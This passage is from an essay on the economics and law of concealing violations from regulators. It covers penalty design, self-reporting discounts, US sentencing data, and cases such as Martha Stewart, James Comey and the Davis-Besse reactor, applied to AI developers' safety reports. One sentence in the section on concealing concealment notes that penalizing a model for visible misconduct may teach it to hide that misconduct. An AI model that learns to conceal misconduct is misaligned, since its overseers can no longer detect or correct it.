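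Raising the penalty for the *violation* makes concealment more attractive. If lawmakers double S to $2 million and leave T at $2 million, the company in the example expects to lose $1 million if it hides nothing and $600,000 if it conceals, so it goes back to concealing. This complicates the economist Gary Becker's well-known 1968 argument. According to *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, Becker argued that fines should be as high as possible because a regulator can then spend less on looking for violations and still deter them. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, assumes instead that offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught. He concludes that the best fine is not necessarily the highest, because high fines lead offenders to spend more on avoiding them.

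The paper on inspections finds that the maximum fine is best when inspections are a surprise, but a lower fine may be best when the regulator announces them, probably because a warning gives violators time to hide their violations.

### Concealing the concealment

The central principle of legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) is that punishing any activity discourages it, but also encourages those who still do it to hide it better. He applies this to penalties for detection avoidance itself, which is anything an offender does to lower the chance of being found out. If shredding files is a crime, people who shred files have a reason to destroy the record of the shredding. If destroying that record is also a crime, they have a reason to hide that too.

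The company can therefore change r in the condition above. Suppose it can spend $50,000 covering its tracks, which cuts the chance that investigators discover the concealment from 20 percent to 5 percent. If there is no penalty for concealment, the money is wasted. If the penalty is $2 million, the $50,000 saves the company $300,000 in expected penalties. Its expected cost falls to $250,000, half of what it would face if it hid nothing, so concealment pays again. Lawmakers could restore deterrence by raising the penalty to $7 million, but that would make further efforts to hide the concealment more valuable. AI developers may face a related problem when they penalize a model for visible misconduct, since the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead.

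People do conceal their own acts of concealment. Sanchirico describes the chain as "always one link longer than the pursuer is willing to follow it." The rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting, then lied at her perjury trial about having lied. The bank Morgan Stanley stonewalled when a court ordered it to produce emails in a fraud lawsuit, and again when the court ordered it to produce documents about the stonewalling.

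The obvious reply is to punish every layer at once. Sanchirico considers three ways of doing so.

Raising a fine that applies equally to every layer of concealment can give an offender more reason to add another layer. In his example, lawmakers raise the fine for any detection avoidance from $400,000 to $1 million, so cutting the chance of paying it by one percentage point is worth $10,000 instead of $4,000. Suppose an offender can spend another $1,000 on hiding her concealment. This cuts her chance of a fine for the concealment by two points but adds one point to her chance of a fine for the extra hiding. The increase in the fine raises the benefit of the extra hiding by $12,000 and its expected cost by only $6,000.

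If the extra hiding cost $1,000, she would have done it even under the old fine, for a net gain of $4,000. If it cost $6,000, the new fine would change her decision, because the hiding is worth $5,000 under the old fine and $10,000 under the new one. Sanchirico expects most cases to work this way, because offenders would not spend money on hiding that raised their overall risk.

Setting heavier penalties for deeper layers of concealment works in theory, because each layer would then risk a larger penalty than the one it helped the offender avoid. For example, if concealing the violation carried a fine of $400,000, hiding that concealment might have to carry a fine of $1 million, and the next layer $1.6 million. But a court would have to determine which layer an act belonged to, and the defendant would have an incentive to make a deeper layer look like a shallower one.

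**Lighter penalties for deeper layers of concealment** encourage the most hiding, and Sanchirico finds that US law roughly follows this pattern. Under the federal sentencing guidelines when he wrote, a typical defendant with no criminal record faced about 18 months for obstruction and about six more for obstructing the obstruction case. Further layers of obstruction added nothing to the sentence. The post-Enron reforms had added five months to the first figure and only one to the second.

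Courts can also punish concealment by making the original wrong easier to prove. In the Morgan Stanley case, the judge first made the bank prove that it had not helped with the fraud, and later told the jury to assume that it had. Sanchirico argues that this has the same weakness as lighter penalties for deeper layers of concealment. Suppose the penalty for shredding is $500,000, and the only consequence of being caught lying about it is that a company's chance of paying rises from 50 to 90 percent. Being caught then adds $200,000 to the company's expected penalty, well below the $500,000 the lie might help it escape.

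Sanchirico concedes that the problem has limits. A penalty that deters some people from shredding files also prevents some efforts to hide the shredding, so the total amount of deeper hiding could rise or fall. Each extra layer also takes more money and often more accomplices, so real chains of concealment probably end sooner than the theory suggests.

He also concedes that penalties for concealment help to deter the original violation, because they make it more expensive to break the rule and hide it. The invented company shows how much, if it cannot change the one-in-five chance that investigators discover its concealment:

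| Penalty for concealment | Cheaper choice for the company | Expected cost of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Conceal | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | Conceal | $200,000 |
| $1 million | Conceal | $300,000 |
| $2 million | Either | $500,000 |
| $4 million | Hide nothing | $500,000 |

A penalty for concealment makes the violation less attractive even if it is too small to stop the concealment. But no such penalty can raise the violation's expected cost above $500,000, because that is the expected cost if the company hides nothing, which it can always choose to do.

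### Making concealment less useful

Sanchirico objects to detection avoidance mainly because it wastes effort. He thinks it makes little sense to count the resources used to investigate but not those used to resist investigation. For example, the chip maker Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day". When he wrote, the Securities and Exchange Commission had about 1,000 full-time enforcement staff, while one association of criminal defense lawyers had 12,500 members.

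He would therefore keep the penalties but shift effort toward evidence procedures that make concealment less effective. In the condition above, this means raising q, the chance of discovering a violation that someone has tried to conceal. If better procedures raise q from 10 to 40 percent, concealment saves the company only $100,000, and a penalty of $500,000 is enough to deter it. Because these procedures do not punish concealment, they also give the company no new reason to hide it.

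Making concealment harder is not enough, because offenders may respond by putting more effort into it. Suppose a regulator questions one more witness, whose honest answers would raise a company's chance of paying a $100,000 penalty by ten percentage points. If $5,000 of coaching can completely neutralize the witness, the company has reason to pay for it, because it avoids $10,000 in expected penalties. The regulator needs a way of questioning that coaching only partly defeats, so that the same spending protects the company less.

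Some existing procedures make lying harder by exploiting the limits of memory. A witness generally has to answer without notes and without seeing the questions in advance, while the questioner can use notes and software to check each answer against earlier ones. Questioners can also change direction when an answer sounds rehearsed, and take turns as the witness tires. These methods are hard on honest witnesses too, but harder on liars, who have to keep an invented story consistent.

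Other procedures exploit the difficulty of keeping a secret within a group. Prosecutors offer immunity or lighter charges to people who testify against the rest, and the law protects whistleblowers and sometimes pays informants. An employee told to shred files may keep a few copies to trade for leniency later. An executive who wanted to hide the April trials in the earlier example would have to worry that any engineer who ran them might disclose them.

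These procedures cost public money and give investigators more opportunities to abuse their power. Sanchirico replies that prosecuting concealment has the same drawbacks. It requires a further investigation, and often a different agency, since the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot bring criminal charges and has to refer cases to the Justice Department. His reply is convincing where the evidence exists and investigators know whom to question, but his proposal helps much less if nobody created the evidence.

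### Concealment that no one can punish

Some ways of avoiding detection are legal. Sanchirico reports that lawyers routinely advise clients not to put things in writing, and that the railroad Union Pacific told its accident investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence."

Nussim and Tabbach, in *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, study offenders who can avoid punishment in several ways. For practical or constitutional reasons, the law cannot punish some of these methods, such as fighting a criminal case zealously or not creating incriminating evidence. They conclude that punishing the other methods does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall or improve deterrence of the original crime. It may even be better to leave some punishable avoidance unpunished, or to subsidize it.

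The invented company shows how such a penalty can fail. Suppose it could stop keeping logs instead of shredding them, which would protect it equally well but cost $30,000 in mistakes and repeated work. With no penalty for shredding, the company keeps logs and shreds them, at an expected cost of $100,000. A $2 million penalty for shredding raises that expected cost to $500,000, so the company stops keeping logs and expects to lose $130,000. The penalty adds only $30,000 to the expected cost of breaking the rule, instead of the intended $400,000, and leaves no logs for investigators to find. An AI developer that feared penalties for hiding a bad test result could similarly decide not to run the test.

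A legal duty to keep logs or run tests would make skipping them riskier. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, compare punishing avoidance after the fact with regulating it in advance, for example by taxing it. They find that advance regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid detection. They also warn that, because of avoidance, harsher punishment for a crime can lead to more of it.

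A higher fine can lead to more violations if a company can pay once to hide many of them. If the company is deciding whether to commit just one violation, a higher fine can only make it less attractive. For example, suppose a factory has ten chances to dump waste, five that would save it $80,000 each and five that would save it $30,000 each. The fine is $100,000 per dump and inspectors catch half of them, so the expected fine is $50,000. The factory dumps only when it would save $80,000, and expects to come out $150,000 ahead. A hidden pipe costing $320,000 would cut the chance of getting caught to 10 percent. The factory would then dump all ten times but expect to come out only $130,000 ahead, so it does not build the pipe.

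If the fine doubles, dumping without the pipe is never profitable. With the pipe, the expected fine is $20,000 per dump, and the factory comes out $30,000 ahead by dumping ten times. The factory therefore builds the pipe, so the higher fine leaves it worse off than before but doubles the amount of dumping. Something similar could happen if a company paid once for a system that hid all its later violations.

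*The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* (Tabbach, 2010) questions whether spending to avoid punishment is always wasteful. An offender who spends heavily this way has already suffered a loss, and that loss may replace a punishment that would cost society more, such as prison. Tabbach still thinks punishing avoidance can be worthwhile, but says the punishment should discourage avoidance as little as possible, or even encourage it.

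Tabbach also argues that Malik's case against maximum penalties holds when the only punishment is a fine, but not when it is prison. A company can only be fined, so Malik's case applies to AI developers. Tabbach's broader argument fits them less well, because fines do not use up resources the way prisons do and because the argument leaves out the value of what a regulator could have learned from the hidden facts.

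### Discounts for confessing

A regulator can also encourage honesty with a *self-report discount*, a lower penalty for people who disclose their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add self-reporting to a standard model in which a regulator catches only some of the people who cause harm. They find that self-reporting saves the regulator money, because it does not have to detect people who report themselves. It also spares those people risk, since they face a certain penalty rather than an uncertain one.

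Suppose a company cannot hide anything and faces a 50% chance of a $1 million penalty. Its average penalty is $500,000, so it should accept a guaranteed fine of slightly less for reporting itself. Breaking the rule still costs it almost as much on average, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

If the company can conceal the violation without penalty, its expected cost is only $100,000, and it will refuse to pay nearly $500,000 to confess. For this case, Robert Innes proposed, in a 2001 paper that Sanchirico describes, setting the fine for self-reporters slightly below what violators would expect to lose by staying silent, including what they would spend on hiding. Violators would then confess instead of wasting money on concealment.

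Penalties for concealment strengthen this scheme. If the penalty for concealment is $1 million, the company expects to lose $300,000 by hiding the violation, so the regulator can set the fine for a confessed violation just below $300,000. The penalty is useful even if every violator confesses and nobody pays it.

Sanchirico objects that violators differ in how well they can hide violations, and a regulator cannot easily tell who is good at it. Suppose a second company is clumsier, and investigators would discover its violation 40 percent of the time even if it tried to hide it. With no penalty for concealment, the clumsy company expects to lose $400,000 and the skilled one $100,000. A fine of $99,000 for self-reporters would persuade both to confess, but the clumsy company would pay only about a quarter of its expected loss. A fine of $399,000 would persuade only the clumsy one. The regulator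 has to give up some deterrence or some confessions, and the companies that are best at hiding violations are the hardest to persuade to confess.

A company can also use confession to conceal, by admitting a small violation to keep investigators away from a large one. Sanchirico suggests this as one explanation for why companies disclosed mostly minor violations under a US environmental self-reporting program.

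A discount for confessing works only while violators are unsure whether investigators will catch them. If a company can still get the discount after investigators have the evidence, it has little reason to confess early. The same reasoning supports the stricter, majority reading of the recantation defense for perjury.

### When investigators respond to silence

*Cover-ups* (Bloch and Kranton, 2022) models investigators who decide whether to look, whereas many of these arguments treat the chance of an investigation as fixed. In the model, an executive learns that an employee is causing harm, perhaps by falsifying regulatory tests. She can report him and pay a reduced "amnesty" penalty, or keep him and the benefits he brings. If she keeps him, a prosecutor who does not know whether anything is wrong decides whether to investigate. A successful investigation brings the executive a penalty at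 least as large as the amnesty one. The same choices then recur in the next period.

The model assumes that both sides are rational and that prosecutors gain personally from exposing a cover-up, for example through promotion. It takes the employee's misconduct as given, so it explains how long cover-ups last rather than why the misconduct starts.

Bloch and Kranton find that reporting by companies and investigation by prosecutors tend to substitute for each other. When executives are more likely to report misconduct, their silence is better evidence that nothing is wrong, so prosecutors investigate less. A successful cover-up also makes the next one safer.

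Suppose a prosecutor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company employs a wrongdoer, and that half of executives who discover a wrongdoer report him. The company reports nothing. Her estimate should fall to 33 percent under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If she then investigates with a method that exposes half of all cover-ups and finds nothing, it should fall to 20 percent. She has less reason to investigate the company again, even if it is hiding a wrongdoer.

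A heavier penalty for concealment makes executives more likely to report, but prosecutors respond by investigating less, both now and later, which restores some of the profit from hiding. Greater public awareness of the harm can reduce cover-ups at first but increase them in the long run. Penalties that rise the longer a cover-up lasts counteract this, because the punishment grows as suspicion fades. A regulator that introduced heavy penalties for false safety reports would therefore have to keep checking companies whose reports looked clean.

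The prosecutors in the model would not do that on their own. If they can commit to a policy in advance, they choose to investigate less often, because frequent investigations would deter the cover-ups they get credit for exposing. This result depends on the prosecutors' incentives. An agency judged on how few companies broke the rules, rather than on how many it caught, would have more reason to keep investigating.

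## What prosecution records and experiments with people show

US judges punish process offenses much more lightly than the statutory maximums suggest. It is harder to establish whether the penalties make anyone more honest, because successful lies leave no court record. Researchers can count such lies in experiments, but participants usually have only small sums of money at stake and face no threat of prosecution.

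### How often judges punish process offenses

Federal courts sentenced 66,662 people in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District*. Only 559 fell under "administration of justice", the category that includes perjury and obstruction. The Commission's *Sentenced Individuals by Type of Crime* shows that this was down from 660 a year earlier. The median sentence for these offenses was nine months, counting probation as zero, and a fifth of the group got only probation.

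| Type of crime | People sentenced | Sent to prison | Mean sentence | Median sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 5,080 | 75% | 22 months | 12 months |
| Tax | 409 | 70% | 17 months | 12 months |
| Administration of justice | 559 | 75% | 13 months | 9 months |
| Food and drug | 44 | 25% | 5 months | 0 months |
| Environmental | 150 | 41% | 3 months | 0 months |

People who interfere with justice get shorter sentences than people who commit fraud, but longer ones than people who break environmental or food and drug laws, who are probably the closest match to people who break an AI safety rule. The comparison is rough because the cases differ in more than the type of crime. For example, some obstruction cases involve threats against witnesses, which would raise the average sentence.

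The category is also imprecise. It probably includes people who failed to appear in court, since the guidelines put that offense under the same heading. It probably leaves out many people who lied to an agency, because judges usually sentence ordinary section 1001 cases under the fraud guideline.

More often, judges punish obstruction by lengthening the sentence for another crime, under guideline 3C1.1. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments* records this increase for 1,355 of 61,239 people in fiscal 2025, or 2.2 percent. The share was 3.0 percent in the Commission's 2005 data. A change in the mix of cases could explain some of the drop.

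Most efforts to avoid detection bring no increase. In fiscal 2025, only 60 of the 810 people who had used encryption or scrambling technology received the obstruction increase.

The 2.2 percent counts only defendants who were caught and whose obstruction a judge accepted as proven, so it does not measure the share who obstruct justice. Nearly 98 percent of defendants plead guilty, so few have the chance to lie at their own trial. The figure would be low whether penalties deterred almost everyone or investigators missed almost all obstruction.

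### The guideline arithmetic

The guidelines give each crime a base level, which judges raise or lower according to the facts. A table then converts the final level and the defendant's criminal record into a sentencing range in months. Judges must calculate the range, but since a 2005 Supreme Court decision they have not had to follow it.

The federal sentencing guidelines set a base offense level of 14 for both obstruction and perjury, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 2 E-K* (2025). For someone with little or no criminal record, the range at level 14 is 15 to 21 months in prison. The commission's amendments effective November 1, 2026 do not change the base level or the sentencing table that converts levels into months.

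Judges add three levels if the offense substantially interfered with justice, for example by ending a felony investigation too early or wasting a lot of public money. For obstruction, they add two levels if the offender destroyed many records or chose an especially important one to destroy. An executive who deleted the one log showing that an AI model failed a safety test would go from level 14 to level 16, which carries 21 to 27 months. If the deletion also substantially interfered with justice, she would reach level 19, which carries 30 to 37 months.

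Most first offenders get shorter sentences than this. A guilty plea usually takes off two levels at these offense levels, and many people with no record get another two off. With both reductions, someone who starts at level 14 finishes at 10, where the range is 6 to 12 months and a judge can replace prison with probation and home detention. The actual median of nine months is in the middle of that range.

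An ordinary lie to an agency can carry an even lighter sentence. The fraud guideline starts at level 6 for a section 1001 offense, which gives a first offender a range of zero to six months. The level rises if the lie caused a financial loss, and a judge can switch to the obstruction guideline if the lie amounted to obstruction. Still, an executive who lies to a federal inspector and pleads guilty may well avoid prison, despite the five-year maximum.

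When obstruction accompanies another crime, guideline 3C1.1 adds two levels to the sentence for that crime. The same two levels mean more months for a worse crime:

| Level of the other crime | Range for a first offender | Range with the obstruction increase |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0–6 months | 6–12 months |
| 14 | 15–21 months | 21–27 months |
| 20 | 33–41 months | 41–51 months |
| 26 | 63–78 months | 78–97 months |

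Obstruction usually adds more to a sentence than the increase alone, because people who obstruct justice usually also lose the reduction for accepting responsibility. A fraudster at level 26 who cooperates and pleads guilty can drop to level 23, where the range is 46 to 57 months. If he obstructs the investigation and loses that reduction, he faces 78 to 97 months. The low end of his range is then 32 months higher, and the increase itself accounts for only 15 of those months.

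A separate conviction for the obstruction may not raise the offense level any further. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a judge generally calculates a level for each different kind of offense and uses the highest. For example, a level 20 fraud rises to 22 with the obstruction increase, so a separate obstruction count at level 14 makes no difference. The older, more complicated rules led to the same result.

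Unlike the statutory maximums, the guidelines also tie the penalty for a cover-up to the crime it hides. If someone obstructs a criminal investigation, the judge uses the sentence for helping the criminal after the fact if it is higher than the sentence for obstruction. The offense level for such help is normally six below that of the hidden crime. Hiding a level 32 crime therefore leads to level 26, or 63 to 78 months, about half of what the crime itself carries. Hiding a level 10 crime still leads to level 14, so covering up a small crime can carry a higher penalty than committing it.

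This is close to Green's view that a cover-up is worse when it hides a more serious wrong. But the rule applies only when the hidden wrong is a crime. If an AI developer destroyed records of a breach that carried only a civil fine, its employees would start at level 14 no matter how dangerous the breach was.

Under a sentencing rule for environmental crimes, someone who falsified records to hide a crime got the same offense level as the crime itself. The 2026 amendments delete the rule because judges had not applied it in five fiscal years.

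### Martha Stewart

Martha Stewart, the founder of a homemaking and media company, is the standard example of someone punished only for the cover-up. In December 2001, her broker's assistant told her that the chief executive of the drug company ImClone was trying to sell his shares in it. She sold hers one day before ImClone announced that regulators had refused to review its cancer drug, and so avoided a loss of about $45,000.

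Stewart told investigators that she and her broker had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. Prosecutors did not believe her, but they never charged her with criminal insider trading. They instead charged her with conspiracy, obstructing an agency proceeding and making false statements. They also charged her with securities fraud, on the theory that her public denials had propped up the shares of her own company, but the judge threw that charge out. In March 2004 a jury convicted her on the other four counts.

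Stewart spent five months in prison and five in home confinement. When she lied, the base level for obstruction was 12, which meant 10 to 16 months, and the judge gave her the least the guidelines allowed. Insider trading with a gain of that size would have been about level 14. The guidelines therefore treated the suspected crime as more serious than the cover-up, even though people cite this case most often to show the opposite. The cover-up was worse for Stewart because prosecutors could prove it. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued her for insider trading, and she settled in 2006 for about $195,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

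No one can tell from one case whether such prosecutions deter lying. The publicity may have led some people to tell investigators the truth and others to stop talking to them.

### The charge of pretext

Critics say that prosecutors use process offenses as a pretext, charging a lie because they cannot prove the crime they care about. The law professors Daniel Richman and William Stuntz made an unusual version of this argument in *Al Capone's Revenge* (2005). Capone ran a violent bootlegging business in Chicago, and in 1931 prosecutors convicted him of tax evasion. Richman and Stuntz worried less about unfairness to Capone than about what others learned from the case. In their view, other gangsters learned to pay their taxes, and voters could not tell how well the government was enforcing the laws against bootlegging and murder, which made it hard to hold prosecutors to account.

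The same argument could apply to AI. An agency might think a developer released a dangerous model but, unable to prove that the release broke any rule, prosecute an error in a safety report instead. Other developers might then hire more lawyers to check their reports and leave their models unchanged.

I find the signaling argument weaker here than in Capone's case, though. Prosecutors didn't charge Capone out of concern about gangsters' tax returns, but an AI regulator depends on safety reports. It therefore wants to tell developers to report truthfully, even if it would also like to send another message.

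Erin Murphy's *Manufacturing Crime* (2009) focuses on how the legal process itself produces offenses. Investigators choose whom to question, when, and about what, and a false answer creates a crime that did not exist before the questioning. Justice Ginsburg raised the same concern in *Brogan*.

Defenders reply that a lie is wrong whatever prompted the question. The US attorney who brought the charges against Stewart in 2003 said, "This criminal case is about lying." In a 2018 memoir, he argued that people once told the truth under oath because they feared hell, and now have to fear jail instead. Stewart, like Bryson before her, could have stayed honest by declining to answer.

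The reply is a good answer to the claim that people like Stewart did nothing wrong, but it does not address the complaint about selective prosecution. If many people lie to investigators and prosecutors charge only a few, the public needs some assurance about how prosecutors choose whom to charge. The sentencing data cannot provide it because they record the offenses people were convicted of but not what prosecutors originally suspected.

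### The case against James Comey

The US attorney in the Stewart case was James Comey, who later led the FBI until President Trump fired him in 2017. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Comey with making a false statement to Congress and obstructing a congressional proceeding. The charges concerned his 2020 Senate testimony, in which he stood by an earlier denial that he had authorized anyone at the FBI to be an anonymous source for news stories. Prosecutors later identified one of the alleged sources as Daniel Richman, a friend of Comey's who co-wrote *Al Capone's Revenge*.

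The indictment came days before the five-year time limit ran out. Trump had just publicly urged his attorney general to act against Comey and other opponents. The US attorney responsible for the case had left under pressure, and the administration had replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, one of Trump's former personal lawyers, who had never worked as a prosecutor.

In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. The same ruling ended a case against New York's attorney general, Letitia James, whom Halligan had charged with bank fraud and with lying to a lender under section 1014. The Justice Department appealed (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump*). At the hearing on September 15, 2026, two of the three judges seemed to agree that the appointment doomed both cases (Law360, *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving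 Comey, James Indictments*). By the end of October the department was pursuing a third criminal case against Comey, and his lawyers were asking a judge to block it (ABC News, 2026, *Lawyers for ex-FBI Director James Comey will ask a judge to block*).

Other prosecutions of this kind have also failed. On November 2, 2026, a magistrate judge in Washington dismissed charges that two former FBI leaders had lied to Congress about how the FBI investigated Hunter Biden, according to Law360's *False Statements Case Against Ex-FBI Officials Tossed*.

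The dismissal of the Comey case did not settle whether he lied or whether the prosecution was vindictive. The president's public demand is strong evidence of a political motive, but a politically motivated charge can still be true. The case shows how easily prosecutors can find something to charge. Senior officials testify for hours, often about events from years before, and a few words can support an indictment. Materiality, the literal-truth rule and other limits meant to prevent abuse did not keep prosecutors from bringing this case. The court dismissed it under a rule about appointments, and a properly appointed prosecutor could have brought the same charges.

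AI developers would face a similar risk. A company that files long technical reports every few months will sometimes get things wrong, and a government that wanted to punish it for other reasons could search the reports for a false statement to prosecute. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false, which would help the company at trial, but it would still have to go through the investigation.

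### Oaths and warnings

Several experiments suggest that an oath has some effect even without a penalty behind it, though it should have little if Comey was right that jail has to replace the fear of hell.

In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues gave people a chance to earn money by lying, after asking some of them to sign an oath to tell the truth. They tried four sets of payoffs and two ways of describing the choice. When the instructions used neutral language, the oath had a weak effect. When the instructions made clear that a false statement was a lie, the oath cut lying by half. People under oath also took longer to decide.

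A later paper by Jacquemet and colleagues, *Who'll Stop Lying Under Oath?* (2020), used a game in which people earned income and declared it for tax. The oath had no effect on people who lied as much as they could. It did affect some of those who lied a little, and they tended to become completely honest rather than slightly more honest.

Janis Zickfeld and colleagues ran the largest test of honesty oaths, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people online in the United Kingdom and the United States to play a tax game for real money. Each person saw one of 21 oaths or none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Experts predicted the results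 better than laypeople, but neither group identified the best oaths.

The wording of an oath matters, so a regulator should test it rather than rely on intuition. Some government agencies made this mistake when they moved the signature line to the top of their forms after a 2012 paper reported that signing first made people more honest. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal et al., 2020) then found no effect in six studies with almost 5,800 participants. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 over fabricated data.

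Because the oath experiments used random assignment, they are good evidence that some promises reduce lying in these games, but not evidence about perjury law. Participants faced no legal penalty for lying, so the experiments measure the effect of a promise alone, whereas a witness in court also faces prison. None of the studies tested how the size of a penalty affects lying, which a lawmaker would most like to know. The participants also played alone for small sums. A developer's safety report passes through engineers, managers and lawyers, a great deal of money may depend on it, and the person who signs it may not have written any of it.

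Warnings about detection have better real-world evidence. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The next year, it sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The audits found almost no tax evasion on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The letters raised reported income only where the taxpayer was the one reporting it.

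The letters warned people that they were more likely to get caught but did not change the penalties. The study therefore supports Sanchirico's preference for better evidence more than it supports heavier sentences. Most Danes declared their wages honestly because the tax authority already had the figures from their employers. AI regulators mostly have nothing like an employer's report to check a developer's statements against.

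### What companies confess

The models of self-reporting predict that companies will confess if the discount on the penalty is large enough. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a generous discount since 1995. It can waive the punitive part of the fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it promptly and fixes it. The agency presented the number of disclosures as a sign that the policy was working.

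In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that the companies disclosed under the policy with those the agency found through its usual enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor. For instance, they were more likely to involve reporting or paperwork and less likely to involve emissions.

There are several possible explanations. Companies may confess to small violations and hide large ones, perhaps to look cooperative. They may also find paperwork errors more easily, since an internal audit consists largely of reading paperwork. Or inspectors may concentrate on serious pollution, which would make the agency's own cases worse than the average violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it includes only violations that someone disclosed or discovered, so any large violations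 that companies successfully hid are missing from both groups.

The study also cannot show whether the policy reduced pollution, because companies might have responded by auditing themselves more carefully and fixing problems without disclosing them. But it does show that the number of disclosures is a poor measure of candor. An AI regulator that received a hundred incident reports in its first year would need to know how serious the incidents were and whether its own inspections were finding worse ones.

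## Lying to regulators of nuclear plants, cars, aircraft and online services

In several industries, companies test their own products and report the results to an agency, which uses them to decide what to allow. AI regulation is starting to work the same way. Some companies in those industries have lied about their results, and their cases show what consequences they faced and how the truth came out, which was seldom because someone confessed for fear of the penalty.

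### The reactor at Davis-Besse

Section 50.9 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations requires that the information a nuclear company sends the agency, and the records it must keep, be complete and accurate. A company can break the rule by honest mistake, though the NRC treats deliberate violations as more serious. A company must also report significant safety information within two working days of identifying it, even if the agency hasn't asked for it.

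The case that led to what was then the largest fine in the history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with a safety bulletin in August 2001. In reactors of a common design, control rods pass through nozzles in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and the cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. A plant in South Carolina had found cracks running around its nozzles. A nozzle cracked this way could break off and shoot out of the lid, letting coolant escape through the hole. The NRC wanted the plants most at risk to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year or explain in writing, under oath, why they could safely wait.

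The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which operated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep it running until its spring refueling shutdown. Shutting down in January would have taken 45 days instead of 34, and the company would have had to buy expensive replacement power. The company argued that past inspections showed the lid was sound. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) with the company lists false statements in four of the letters the company sent. One was that workers had inspected the entire lid in 1996. The engineer in charge of that inspection had estimated at the time that he saw 50 or 60 percent of the lid, and he later approved the letter.

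An expert witness for the prosecution went through the inspection videos and counted the nozzles. The results appear in a 2010 appeals court opinion that the NRC (2010) attached to a filing:

| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it had inspected or viewed, out of 69 | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough for the required examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
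| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The court noted that the company did not say in its letter whether a nozzle it had "viewed" was visible enough for a proper examination. That vagueness might have helped the defense in a perjury trial, but it helps less under section 50.9, which requires information to be complete as well as accurate.

The claim about 1996 mattered most because the company's safety calculation started from it. If every nozzle was free of leaks when that inspection ended in May 1996, no dangerous crack could have started earlier. In the company's worst case, a crack would take seven and a half years to reach an unsafe size, so none would be unsafe before late 2003. But if workers had properly examined only 28 nozzles, a crack in any of the other 41 could have been older, and the calculation couldn't establish that those nozzles were safe until then.

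NRC staff still had doubts, so in November 2001 an engineering manager, David Geisen, showed them excerpts from the videos. An NRC official testified that Geisen used the remote to skip ahead, and that Geisen said he wasn't showing the 2000 video because it was even worse. Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 video. Within weeks the agency agreed to let the plant run until February 16, 2002.

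During the shutdown, workers found a football-sized cavity in the lid by chance when a cracked nozzle moved. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than four-tenths of an inch thick. NRC inspectors investigating the damage then noticed problems in the company's letters.

The NRC proposed a far larger fine for the leak than for the lies. *EA-05-071* (2005), the notice proposing the fines, sought $5 million for running the reactor with a leak, $110,000 for false records and $120,000 for false answers to the bulletin. Two violations over cleaning and repairs added $220,000. The gap arose partly because the NRC could fine each day of operation with the leak separately, up to a total of about $75 million, while a cap held the fine for each kind of deception to a single day's maximum. Without the cap, the NRC's usual method would have doubled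 the standard fine for each kind of deception.

In January 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The deception cost the company about $28.2 million in all, more than five times the $5.2 million for the leak and the neglected maintenance.

A heavier penalty for the lie is easier to defend here than in most cases because the lie prolonged a danger. The NRC said it would have shut the plant immediately had it known about the leak. The size of the penalty is harder to defend as deterrence. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), it reflected the revenue the company gained by misleading the agency. A penalty that only matches the gain is too small to deter lies that can go undetected, and only luck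 exposed this one. The two-year shutdown may have cost the company more than the fines, but it resulted from the damage and would have happened even if the company had never lied.

### The engineers' trials

Prosecutors charged Geisen under section 1001, the false-statement law, along with systems engineer Andrew Siemaszko and contractor Rodney Cook. Juries convicted the two engineers on three counts each and acquitted Cook, who had coordinated the company's answers. Neither engineer went to prison. Geisen got four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko got three years of probation and a $4,500 fine, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009). Four other employees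 signed agreements that deferred their prosecution.

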